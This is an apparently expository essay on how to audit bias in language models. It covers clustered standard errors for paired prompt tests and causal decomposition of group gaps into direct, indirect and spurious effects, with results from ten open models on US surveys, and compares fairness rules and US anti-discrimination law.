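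Dependence between prompts is a more serious problem. McNemar's test treats every pair as independent, but BID fills the same template with many combinations of attributes. A confusing sentence in a template may affect all the pairs made from it in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the first example came from 100 templates with ten pairs each, and all ten pairs from a template always had the same result. The 70 discordant pairs in one direction would then come from seven templates, and the 30 in the other direction from three. Chance could easily produce a seven-to-three split, and counting templates instead of pairs would give a statistic of 1.6 instead of 16.

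The real dependence is probably weaker than that, but it can be large. Miller found that allowing for related questions made standard errors 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. If the factor for BID were as high as for DROP, a UCS would have to exceed about 36 to be significant, and only 19 of the 105 would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

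### How far wording moves the results

Each template is also only one of many ways to pose a question. *BiAxisBias* turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, modelled on existing benchmarks, and tested eight models on them. When the models were ranked by measured bias, nine of the 28 pairs changed order at least once between tasks, so the choice of task partly determined which model looked more biased.

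In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) varied whether the prompt presented two options separately or side by side. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. On a set of gender stereotypes, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.77 when it had to choose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped association, but its score had an absolute value of just 0.06 when it judged each one separately. When the researchers asked for a direct answer instead of step-by-step reasoning, the side-by-side score fell to 0.00.

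Part of the first gap comes from the measure. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent one, whereas separate yes-or-no questions show it as a slight difference. The gap disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer, as BID's passages do, so BID may be less sensitive to the choice of measure.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026), scores from three wordings of the same 15 questions had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.47. But one wording was about how many people hold a view and another about how common it is in public discussion, so the wordings were not true paraphrases. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to the fact that it was a test.

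The direction of an effect seems more stable than its size. When Shafiei and colleagues reworded their question about moral dilemmas in three ways, the size of the bias varied, but harmful changes remained more common than helpful ones in 16 of 18 combinations of model and wording. Elbouanani and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt, or replacing verbal labels with numbers, slightly increased the bias scores without changing their direction. They still list sensitivity to phrasing as a limitation.

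### A better analysis

The auditor should start with the difference in error rates and calculate it separately for each pair, using several answers to each version. Let Dᵢ be the difference for pair i, D̄ the average over all n pairs, and t a template. Miller's formula for comparing two models on related questions also works for comparing two versions of a text:

standard error = (1/n) × √[ Σₜ ( Σ_{i in t} (Dᵢ − D̄) )² ].

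The inner sum adds the deviations within a template before squaring them, so the standard error grows when pairs from the same template tend to deviate in the same direction.

In the example with 100 templates, the standard error is 3.1 points. The auditor would report a difference of 4 points with a 95% interval from −2 to 10, along with the counts of 70 and 30 and the number of templates. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 points and an interval from 2 to 6, which wrongly excludes zero.

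Alternatively, one can repeatedly draw whole templates at random, with replacement, and recalculate the difference each time. One can also fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between templates. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), such a model uses one average level of dependence for all templates, so Miller's formula is safer when some templates are much more repetitive than others. The *evalci* (2026) software package calculates paired and clustered intervals. With few templates, the usual intervals can be too narrow. Dobriban cites research by Bowyer and colleagues showing that these intervals can be inaccurate with 100 data points or fewer.

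Adding templates usually helps more than adding prompts from the same template. *BiAxisBias* compared two ways of allocating 200 responses per model, using the average over 360 templates as the reference. Using one template for all 200 gave an average error of 10.63 percentage points, while spreading them at random over the whole set gave 1.86. The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 20.6% to 4.8%. The templates differed in task, role and tone as well as wording, so the improvement doesn't come from wording alone.

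Marcuzzi and colleagues come close to this standard. They sampled 25 answers to each prompt, reported intervals, and tested some of their models and benchmarks on 54 variants of the prompt.

### When a simple pair is not enough

Sometimes an auditor can't run both versions under the same conditions, for example because the developer has replaced the model. The auditor can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group of results with the change in another. Suppose that after an update, errors fall from 12% to 9% on anti-stereotype passages and from 6% to 5% on ordinary passages. The improvement specific to stereotypes is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both error rates would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, which the auditor can't observe.

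*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) uses this method to study how a biased message from a user affects a model's reasoning. The biases are errors of judgement, such as underestimating how long a task will take, rather than social stereotypes. The study also includes a third condition, in which the earlier message is neutral. Llama-3.1-8B had an average bias score of 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.401 after a biased one and 0.436 after a neutral one. Having any earlier message increased the bias, and biased content reduced it relative to neutral content. Without the neutral condition, the scores would have suggested that the biased content made the model more biased.

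Weerasekara and colleagues also used synthetic control, which compares the affected case with a weighted average of several unaffected cases. To check the result, the researcher repeats the calculation for each unaffected case, where the estimated effect should be close to zero. Synthetic control shares the abbreviation SCM with structural causal models, but it estimates an effect without requiring equations for how the variables produce one another.

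## Splitting a group difference into direct, indirect and spurious effects

A paired test measures the effect of one edit to a prompt. Auditors also have to explain gaps that no edit produced, such as a salary difference between the men and women in a thousand biographies that a language model wrote. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) derived a formula that splits such a gap into a direct effect of the protected attribute, an indirect effect through things it influences, such as education, and a spurious effect from things that are correlated with it but not caused by it, such as age. Plečko (2026) extends this formula to systems that generate the education and age as well as the salary.

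### The standard fairness model

A full causal diagram requires a decision about every pair of variables. The standard fairness model asks only that the analyst sort the variables into four groups:

- X, the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1;
- Z, the confounders, which X does not influence;
- W, the mediators, which X may influence;
- Y, the outcome.

Arrows run from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A dashed two-headed arrow connects X and Z because the two can be associated without either causing the other. For example, race doesn't change anyone's age, but racial groups in a country can differ in average age.

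*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) applies the model to software that Florida courts used to predict reoffending. The software classed non-White defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White defendants. Z contains age and gender, and W contains juvenile offences, earlier offences and the degree of the charge. The analyst doesn't have to specify how the variables within Z or within W affect each other. But the model assumes that no unrecorded variable influences more than one group of variables, apart from whatever connects X and Z.

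### Defining the effects

Let W₀ be the values that a person's mediators would take if X were 0, and W₁ the values if X were 1. Y(1, W₀) is then the outcome with X set to 1 but the mediators left as they would have been under X = 0. With group 0 as the baseline, the three effects are

direct = E[Y(1, W₀) | X = 0] − E[Y(0, W₀) | X = 0]

indirect = E[Y(1, W₁) | X = 0] − E[Y(1, W₀) | X = 0]

spurious = E[Y(1, W₁) | X = 1] − E[Y(1, W₁) | X = 0].

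The first line takes the members of group 0 and changes only how the outcome responds to their group. The second gives the same people the mediators they would have had in the other group. The third compares the two actual groups with X set to 1 for everyone, so any remaining difference comes from the confounders. When the three lines are added, the middle terms cancel and leave E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0], the observed gap. (Plečko defines the indirect and spurious effects in the reverse direction and subtracts them, but reports them with the signs used here.)

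*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives general definitions of direct and indirect effects for whole populations. In its hiring example, the direct effect is how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect corresponds to a policy of preventing employers from learning an applicant's gender, so that gender could affect hiring only through applicants' qualifications.

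Conditioning on X = 0 matters when the direct effect varies across the population. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. The direct effect averages to zero over all applicants, half of whom are young, but not over the women alone (X = 0), because they are more often young than the men are.

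Nobody can observe Y(1, W₀) for a real person, who can't have one group's career and the other group's label. But if the standard fairness model holds, Zhang and Bareinboim showed that ordinary data are enough to calculate the averages. All of them have the form

A(a, b, c) = Σ E[Y | X = a, z, w] × P(w | X = b, z) × P(z | X = c),

where the sum covers every combination of z and w. The letter a is the group that enters the outcome equation, b the group that enters the mediators' equation, and c the group that supplies the confounders. The direct effect is A(1, 0, 0) − A(0, 0, 0), the indirect effect is A(1, 1, 0) − A(1, 0, 0), and the spurious effect is A(1, 1, 1) − A(1, 1, 0). Each effect switches one of the three letters from 0 to 1.

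### A worked example

Suppose W is 1 for applicants with a degree and Y is 1 for those who get an interview. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume no confounders, so the spurious effect is zero. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Interview rate with a degree | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Interview rate without a degree | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Group 0's overall interview rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and group 1's is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, so the gap is −0.18. Combining group 0's degrees with group 1's interview rates gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The change from 0.64 to 0.54 is the direct effect, −0.10, and the change from 0.54 to 0.46 is the indirect effect, −0.08.

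An analyst cannot tell from the size of a gap alone whether it comes from a direct or an indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with two models of admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In one model, men are 20 points more likely than women to choose science departments, and the admission rate in science departments is 70 points higher than in other departments. This produces the whole gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14) with no direct effect. In the other model, the department makes no difference to admission, and the university directly favours men by 14 points. An analyst who also knew each applicant's department could tell the models apart by comparing men's and women's admission rates within departments.

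Direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the direct effect was −0.81, but an indirect effect of almost the same size offset it, leaving a gap of only 0.009. In another of their examples, there is a large gap but no direct or indirect effect, so the gap is entirely spurious. A company hires only people with more education, in a society where education makes people less religious. As a result, it hires believers less often even though it ignores religion.

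### Two choices that affect the split

In the worked example, belonging to group 1 lowers an applicant's interview rate by 0.10 with or without a degree, so the split is the same whether we change the treatment or the degrees first. Now suppose group 1's interview rates are 0.6 with a degree and 0.4 without one, so that group membership affects only graduates' rates. The overall gap is −0.16, and the formulas above split it into −0.12 direct and −0.04 indirect. Changing the degrees first and the treatment second would give −0.08 for each. Both splits are correct, but they describe different comparisons. The first measures the direct effect as the change in group 0's interview rate if its graduates were treated like group 1's, and group 0 has more graduates.

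In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) divide the indirect effect of race or gender on a résumé score into one part that passes through education and experience and another that passes through the applicant's name and address. The result can depend on which part changes first, so they average over both orders. This division does not settle whether an employer may rely on either path. They also built 60,800 résumés for five occupations in which education, experience, names and home states vary with race, gender and age roughly as they do in US population data. Assigning names at random would break those connections and leave no realistic indirect effect to measure. Among eight résumé-screening models, they found five patterns of discrimination that overall gaps did not distinguish.

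The list of mediators matters at least as much as the order. "Direct" means only that an effect does not pass through a mediator on the list. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analysed the Adult dataset, a standard set of income records, and found that women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. It classed about 16 of those points as direct. If women and men work in differently paid occupations and the analyst leaves occupation off the list, the resulting income gap counts as part of the direct effect, even if every employer pays men and women in the same job equally.

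### When the model writes the whole person

A conventional prediction system, such as one that scores loan applications, replaces only the equation for Y with its own, because the applicants already have their own ages, education and incomes. A language model that writes a biography replaces the other equations too, including those for race and age if the prompt doesn't mention them.

There is good evidence that these versions differ from reality. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers with ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, work, education and crime. One question was whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana. For open models, they could read the probability of each answer, and for closed models, they could repeat the question and count the answers. They concluded that the models performed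 poorly overall and had not learned the real distributions from their training text.

In the worked example, suppose a language model uses the same interview rates for both groups, 0.8 with a degree and 0.4 without. It gives 60% of group 0 a degree, as in the real data, but only 15% of group 1. Group 1's interview rate is then 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the gap is again −0.18, but now all of it is indirect. An auditor who compared only the gaps would conclude that the model had reproduced the real world exactly, when it had removed the direct effect and more than doubled the indirect one.

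### Replacing one mechanism at a time

Plečko puts the real world and the generative model into one diagram by adding a selector variable, S, which is set to "rw" for the real world or "gm" for the generative model. Arrows run from S to X and Z together, to W, and to Y. In mechanism replacement, an analyst sets S separately for each of these three targets, for example to take the outcome equation from the model while keeping the real-world equations for everything else.

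The switches fit into the formula for A without changing its shape. Each factor gets a superscript that states its source:

Σ E^{s_Y}[Y | X = a, z, w] × P^{s_W}(w | X = b, z) × P^{s_Z}(z | X = c).

Plečko proves that this expression equals the corresponding average potential outcome if the diagram is right. An analyst can estimate every quantity in it from survey records and generated text. The expression now has six settings, because the analyst chooses which group goes into each factor and whether that factor comes from the survey or the model.

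Theorem 1 in Plečko's paper uses these averages to explain how the real gap becomes the model's gap. The difference between the two gaps is the sum of the changes in the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Each of those changes is itself the sum of three steps:

1. The model's outcome equation replaces the real one.
2. The model's equation for the mediators replaces the real one.
3. The model's distribution of the protected attribute and confounders replaces the real one.

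That makes nine terms. The proof only adds and subtracts the intermediate stages, as in the split of a single gap. For a conventional prediction system, steps 2 and 3 contribute nothing because the system never replaces those equations. In the worked example there is no Z, so two steps are enough:

| Source of the equations | Gap | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees and interviews from the real world | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
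| Degrees from the real world, interviews from the model | −0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Degrees and interviews from the model | −0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |

The model's outcome equation removes the direct effect, which narrows the gap by 0.10, but its equation for degrees widens the gap by the same amount. The model already treats equally qualified applicants alike, so a developer who wanted to change its behaviour would have to look at how it assigns education.

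### Turning stories into data

To estimate the nine terms, Plečko needs four datasets for each language model. The first is the survey. The others replace a growing share of each survey record with the model's own output, as here for marijuana use:

| Dataset | Facts that the prompt supplies | Facts that the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | – | – |
| Outcome replaced | Race, age, sex, education, income | Marijuana use |
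| Outcome and mediators replaced | Race, age, sex | Education, income, marijuana use |
| Everything replaced | Only the year, country and population | All six |

Plečko prompts the model to write a story of under 200 words that mentions every listed fact, and gives it the possible values for the facts it has to fill in. A second language model, the annotator (Llama 3.3 70B), then reads the story and answers a multiple-choice question about each fact. Plečko sampled the stories at temperature 1 to reflect the variety that users would see, but took the annotator's most probable answer to each question, so the annotation added no randomness.

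A person checked 140 of the annotator's answers. In 4.9% of cases the story didn't contain enough information to decide, and in the rest the annotator agreed with the person 96.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to measure large effects. For effects of two or three points, it would be useful to know whether errors were equally common for both racial groups, since the annotator can see the character's race in the story.

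In principle, an analyst could replace the parts in a different order. For example, they could combine the model's ages and races with the real equation for education, but they would have to estimate that equation from a limited number of survey records. Replacing the outcome first, then the mediators, then the rest avoids this estimation, because the model can always continue from real facts.

The first of the mixed datasets closely resembles a paired test in which an auditor would submit every White person's record a second time with only the race changed. The average difference in the model's answers would be the direct effect under the model's outcome equation, and the auditor wouldn't need to estimate anything from different people's records. Plečko instead uses each record once, with the person's real race, and adjusts statistically for the differences between the groups.

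### Ten models and three surveys

Plečko tested ten open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three US surveys from 2023. Each dataset had 8,192 rows, sampled to represent the national population. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) provided data on monthly marijuana use, and the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) provided data on diabetes. Both were used to compare White people with a minority group of African-American and Hispanic people. The American Community Survey (ACS) was used to compare employed men and women on whether they earned less than $50,000 a year.

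The surveys themselves show quite different patterns. The figures are in percentage points with 95% intervals, and a positive number means the outcome is more common among minorities or women.

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use (NSDUH) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes (BRFSS) | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Low income (ACS) | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

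The diabetes row shows why the split is useful. The direct and indirect effects add up to 8.4 points, but the total gap is only 3.2 points because the minority group is younger and younger people have less diabetes. The mediators are education, income, body mass index and exercise, so the 5.7 "direct" points include any effects of race that may run through other factors, such as access to health care.

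For each model, Plečko compared nine effects per survey (three at each of three stages of replacement) with the real ones. The model amplifies an effect if the effect keeps its sign and gets larger, dampens it if it keeps its sign and gets smaller, and reverses it if the sign changes.

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
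| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

In the table, the models amplified 15% to 44% of effects and reversed 7% to 44%. These seem to be shares of all 27 effects per model, including the six that favour the minority group, because 7% and 15% correspond to 2 and 4 out of 27. Plečko describes them as shares of the effects that put minorities or women at a disadvantage, but there are only 21 of those per model.

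Many of the labels also rest on very small effects. Three of the nine survey effects are indistinguishable from zero, and they account for nine of each model's 27 labels. For example, the indirect effect on marijuana use is 0.2 points in the survey. For Gemma 3 27B it is −1.1, −0.4 and 1.0 points at the three stages, which counts as two reversals and an amplification, although none of these figures differs significantly from zero. The percentages are better evidence that the models depart from the surveys than of how often they make a real disparity worse.

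Plečko then tested whether models from the same developer resemble each other. Each model's 27 effects form a "bias signature", and the distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding effects. The closest pair, at 0.35, was Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, which come from different developers. The two Llama models were 0.39 apart, the two Qwen models 0.62 and the two Gemma models 1.22. The average distance between models from the same developer was 0.80. When Plečko shuffled the developer labels 5,000 times, the average was 0.76, so there was no evidence that models from the same developer are more alike than other models (p = 0.62).

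The test included only four pairs of related models, so it could have missed a real resemblance. One of those pairs is doubtful because DeepSeek-R1 32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A distance of 0.80 is an average difference of 3 points per effect, which is no more than the margin of error on many of the individual estimates.

### Marijuana and diabetes

In the NSDUH survey, minority adults were 3.8 points less likely than White adults of the same age, sex, education and income to use marijuana every month. When Gemma 3 27B supplied only the answer about marijuana, this direct effect was −1.8 ± 2.7 points. When it also supplied education and income, the direct effect was +4.3 ± 2.9 points. The spurious effect grew from 1.8 to 6.7 points. Combined with a small indirect effect, these effects made marijuana use 10.6 points more common among minority adults than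 White adults in the stories, whereas it was 1.8 points less common in the survey.

New values for education and income can change the direct effect, even though it bypasses them by definition, because it is an average over people with different values of these mediators. Suppose a model makes minority characters 10 percentage points more likely to use marijuana if they are poor and 5 points less likely if they are not. The average is −2 points when 20% of characters are poor and +4 when 60% are, although the effect at each income level is the same.

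That explanation assumes that the model's outcome equation stays the same whether the prompt supplies a person's income or the model makes it up. But the equation could change if, for example, the model mentions marijuana before it generates the income, or responds differently to a prompt with more blanks to fill in. Some of the 6.1-point change that Plečko attributes to the mediators could then come from the change in the outcome equation.

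The reversal also disappears at the last stage. When Gemma invented everything, including race and age, the direct effect was −1.0 ± 8.3 points, an interval wide enough to include both the survey's figure and the opposite one. The +4.3 points are evidence of a stereotype in stories where the user specifies a person's race, age and sex, but not in stories where the model invents the person from scratch.

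The reversal in Qwen 3.5 27B's stories about diabetes did persist under full replacement. Diabetes was 9.7 points less common among the minority characters than among the White ones, whereas in the survey it was 3.2 points more common. The direct effect was 5.7 points in the survey and −1.8 ± 1.6 in the stories, the indirect effect was 2.7 and −6.3 ± 1.5, and the spurious effect was −5.2 and −1.6 ± 3.3.

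The two reversals in this result have different causes. Qwen's outcome equation accounts for most of the change in the direct effect, which fell to 0.2 points when the model generated only the diagnosis. The indirect effect barely changed at that stage, remaining at 3.2 points. It fell to −0.1 when Qwen also generated education, income, weight and exercise, and to −6.3 when it generated race, age and sex as well. Asking Qwen about diabetes in people with complete profiles would have revealed the change in the direct effect but not the change in the indirect effect.

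### The survey as a reference point

These comparisons measure how far a model departs from the survey, not how unfair it is. A model that matched the ACS would give women an income below $50,000 about 11 percentage points more often than men. Okanović and colleagues point out that a language model with the real-world distribution "would simply reproduce existing disparities". Conversely, Qwen's near-zero direct effect of race on diabetes is an error by the survey's standard, but it would be desirable in a system meant to treat people with the same profile alike.

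A good result depends on the use. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues imagine a 45-year-old woman with persistent fatigue who asks a language model how likely she is to have diabetes. She needs an accurate figure, so the model should account for real differences in risk between groups. An analyst creating fictional applicants to test an employment service may prefer to leave out some real differences. Choosing which effects to leave out is a moral and legal decision, and the decomposition doesn't determine it.

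Okanović and colleagues built a system that treats the survey as a starting point in this way. It fits a statistical model to the survey, removes whichever effects the user selects, and draws a person's attributes from the adjusted population. The language model then has to write a story around those attributes. They tested the system with four language models and five outcomes, from employment to diabetes. When they removed all three effects, the 95% interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 cases.

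Unlike Plečko's framework, the system also covers requests that run against the causal order, such as guessing a person's sex from their salary. It first removes the selected effects, then makes the guess from the adjusted population. If all the effects of sex are removed, salary provides no information about sex beyond what age and the other confounders provide.

The language model is unchanged, since the fairness of the attributes comes from the record that the system places in the prompt. The model still generates everything else in the story, such as a character's hobbies or the warmth of the description, and these details may follow a stereotype.

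## Which mediators may carry an acceptable influence

Splitting a salary gap between men and women into direct, indirect and spurious effects doesn't show how much of the gap is bias. The effect that runs through education is the same size whether women decided against a degree or universities turned them away. To call part of the gap biased, an analyst also needs a rule about which paths from sex to salary are acceptable.

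The main rules disagree about the example from Okanović and colleagues in which an analyst gives a language model a fictional applicant's sex and age and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary. Suppose the women in the stories earn $10,000 a year less than the men on average, the two groups have the same ages, and the effects simply add up. The invented gap has four parts:

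- $3,000 comes directly from sex.
- $2,000 comes through employment alone, because women in the stories work fewer hours than men with the same education.
- $4,000 comes through education alone.
- $1,000 comes through education and then employment, because less educated people work fewer hours.

| Rule | Paths that count as bias | Biased part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the direct effect counts | Direct | $3,000 |
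| Paths through education are exempt | Direct, employment alone | $5,000 |
| Paths through employment are exempt | Direct, education alone | $7,000 |
| Every effect of sex counts | All four | $10,000 |

### The court test and the direct effect

Pearl bases the direct-effect rule on a test from a US appeals court. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl takes "everything else" to include qualifications, so the lawsuit concerns only whether sex influences the decision directly, not how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring.

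The test doesn't specify the values at which to hold everything else constant. Suppose the language model gives women who work full-time $6,000 less than men who do, but gives part-time men and women the same salary. The controlled direct effect, as Pearl calls it, is $6,000 if everyone works full-time and zero if everyone works part-time. The natural direct effect, which Pearl considers the literal translation of the court's test, leaves each person's hours as they are. If 80% of the men work full-time, treating the men as women would lower their average salary by $4,800.

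Pearl is describing what the parties to a discrimination case have to prove, which is a narrower claim than that indirect effects are fair.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a much stricter rule. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′ of the protected attribute A. Here X is the rest of the person's record and U is the noise. To check the condition, an analyst infers the noise from the record, changes the attribute, and recalculates everything that depends on it. Education and employment change along with sex, so all $10,000 in the example counts as bias.

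Suppose being a woman reduces a person's education by one year on average, and a female applicant has 15 years. In the counterfactual where she is a man, she has 16. A system that predicts salary from years of education would predict different salaries in the two cases, even if it never receives the applicant's sex. To predict the same salary in both, it could use only variables that sex doesn't affect, such as age, or add the missing year back for women, which requires knowing the applicant's sex. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for car insurance. In their example, race and aggressive driving both affect whether people drive red cars, but only aggressive driving affects the accident rate. A linear prediction from the car's colour alone is unfair, but adding race as an input makes it fair.

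Kusner and colleagues tested the idea by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students. The root mean square error was 0.873 for a model using all the data, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. The loss of accuracy is modest but hard to interpret, because Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex bias the recorded grades themselves. If so, a fair prediction should differ from those grades.

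Counterfactual fairness does not require groups to have equal average outcomes. If women in some population were older on average than men, a fair system could still use age, and the resulting spurious difference would remain.

### Exempting chosen paths

An analyst can also take a position between these two rules by deciding path by path which influences are acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, start from the same court test as Pearl but define discrimination as the presence of certain path-specific effects, meaning effects along a set of paths that the analyst chooses.

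*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers two ways to decide which mediators are acceptable. From the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. The attribute influences a resolving variable in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. If education is the only resolving variable in the example, $5,000 counts as bias. If there are no resolving variables, all $10,000 counts as bias, as it does under counterfactual fairness.

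From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, an observable variable that is closely associated with the attribute but should not affect the decision. Names and zip codes can be proxies. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) treats any effect of race on loan approval through the applicant's zip code as indirect discrimination.

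A system is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to any of its values gives the same distribution of decisions, so the bias effect of the proxy is zero. For a language model, the obvious proxy is the word "female" in the prompt. If the prompt doesn't specify education or employment, changing that word can change both, as well as the salary. The whole $10,000 then counts as bias under the benevolent rule, even though that rule accepts a path by default.

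The choice of resolving variables also affects whether hiding a person's sex is a good remedy. Suppose education is a resolving variable, and working hours depend on both education and sex. A system given an applicant's sex can correct the hours for the unacceptable influence of sex and keep the acceptable influence of education, whereas a system without that information can remove the unacceptable influence only by ignoring hours, which loses both.

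Kilbertus and colleagues prove that records alone can be insufficient to detect a violation, even when people agree on which variables are resolving. They construct two sets of equations that produce identical data, but the most accurate predictor relies on a resolving variable under one set and uses the protected attribute directly under the other. An auditor of a language model can often avoid this problem by keeping the education in the prompt the same and changing only the sex. However, no experiment can establish that education should count as a resolving variable.

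The related legal concept of business necessity lets an employer use a criterion that disadvantages a group if the criterion serves a genuine business need. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) use this concept to connect two statistical standards that usually conflict. Statistical parity requires equal average predictions for both groups. Predictive parity requires that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome, regardless of group. Exempting no paths leads towards statistical parity, exempting all of them leads towards predictive parity, and most practical policies fall between the two.

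### The dispute over qualifications

The main premises of the argument for exempting education are that education affects how well people do a job and that an employer isn't responsible for what happened to applicants before they applied. If both are true, an employer who pays graduates more is using a legitimate standard, even if fewer women have degrees.

Whether education affects performance varies by job and has to be tested with evidence. A degree may be essential for a structural engineer and irrelevant for a warehouse worker. Even where education matters, an employer can give it too much weight. If a degree makes someone $4,000 more productive and the employer pays $10,000 more for it, a blanket exemption for education would treat the extra $6,000 as acceptable too.

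*Mind the Gap* (2024) addresses a version of this problem in systems that turn predictions into yes-or-no decisions. If a company interviews everyone with at least a 50% predicted chance of success, applicants at 49% and 51% get opposite answers. A small difference between groups' predictions can therefore become a large difference in their interview rates. Weak business necessity allows a path to carry only the difference in the predictions, while strong business necessity also allows it to carry the amount that the cut-off adds.

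The premise about responsibility is more controversial. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Some employers refuse to hire members of one group out of prejudice, and people without jobs default more often. The bank isn't prejudiced, and employment does predict repayment, but a borrower who was refused a job because of prejudice is then refused a loan for being unemployed.

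*Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, an article on US constitutional law, defends a principle against compounding injustice. It proposes that courts ask why sex predicts a trait and, if past injustice is the likely reason, presume that using sex as a stand-in for the trait is unlawful. The proposal concerns classifications by sex, so applying it to mediators such as education or employment would extend it.

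The bank could object that ignoring employment makes it bear the consequences of discrimination that others committed. Kusner and colleagues concede that this may seem unfair to banks. They hope that fairer lending would lead to more successful businesses owned by women and so weaken the prejudice over time, but they offer no evidence on how large that effect would be.

Some defenders of exemptions also appeal to choice. In the Berkeley admissions case, women applied more often to courses with high rejection rates. Kusner and colleagues judge the resulting gap acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of course, and they define a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness that allows it. So even counterfactual fairness, the strictest of the rules, has an exemption, and the disagreement is about when to use it. Discrimination can influence a choice, as when a woman avoids engineering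 because she expects engineers to treat her badly.

The strongest reason not to exempt education automatically is that holding it fixed can hide discrimination completely. Suppose universities reject half of the women they would have admitted as men, and employers then pay all graduates equally. A comparison of women and men with the same education finds no pay gap. That result correctly describes the employers, but it doesn't show that discrimination has no effect on women's pay.

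A more detailed diagram can narrow the dispute. If the data include who applied to university as well as who got in, the analyst can separate the difference in applications from the difference in admissions and exempt only the difference in applications. The two sides might then agree that the admissions part is unjust but still disagree about whether an employer has to make up for it, which more data would not resolve.

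### US and EU law

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and *Mind the Gap* interprets the ban on it as a ban on direct effects of that attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Plečko and Bareinboim interpret the ban on disparate impact as a limit on how much disparity may come through causal paths that business necessity doesn't justify.

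Education was the mediator in the case that established disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma. The requirement excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than White ones, and the company hadn't shown that having a diploma was related to performance in the jobs that required one.

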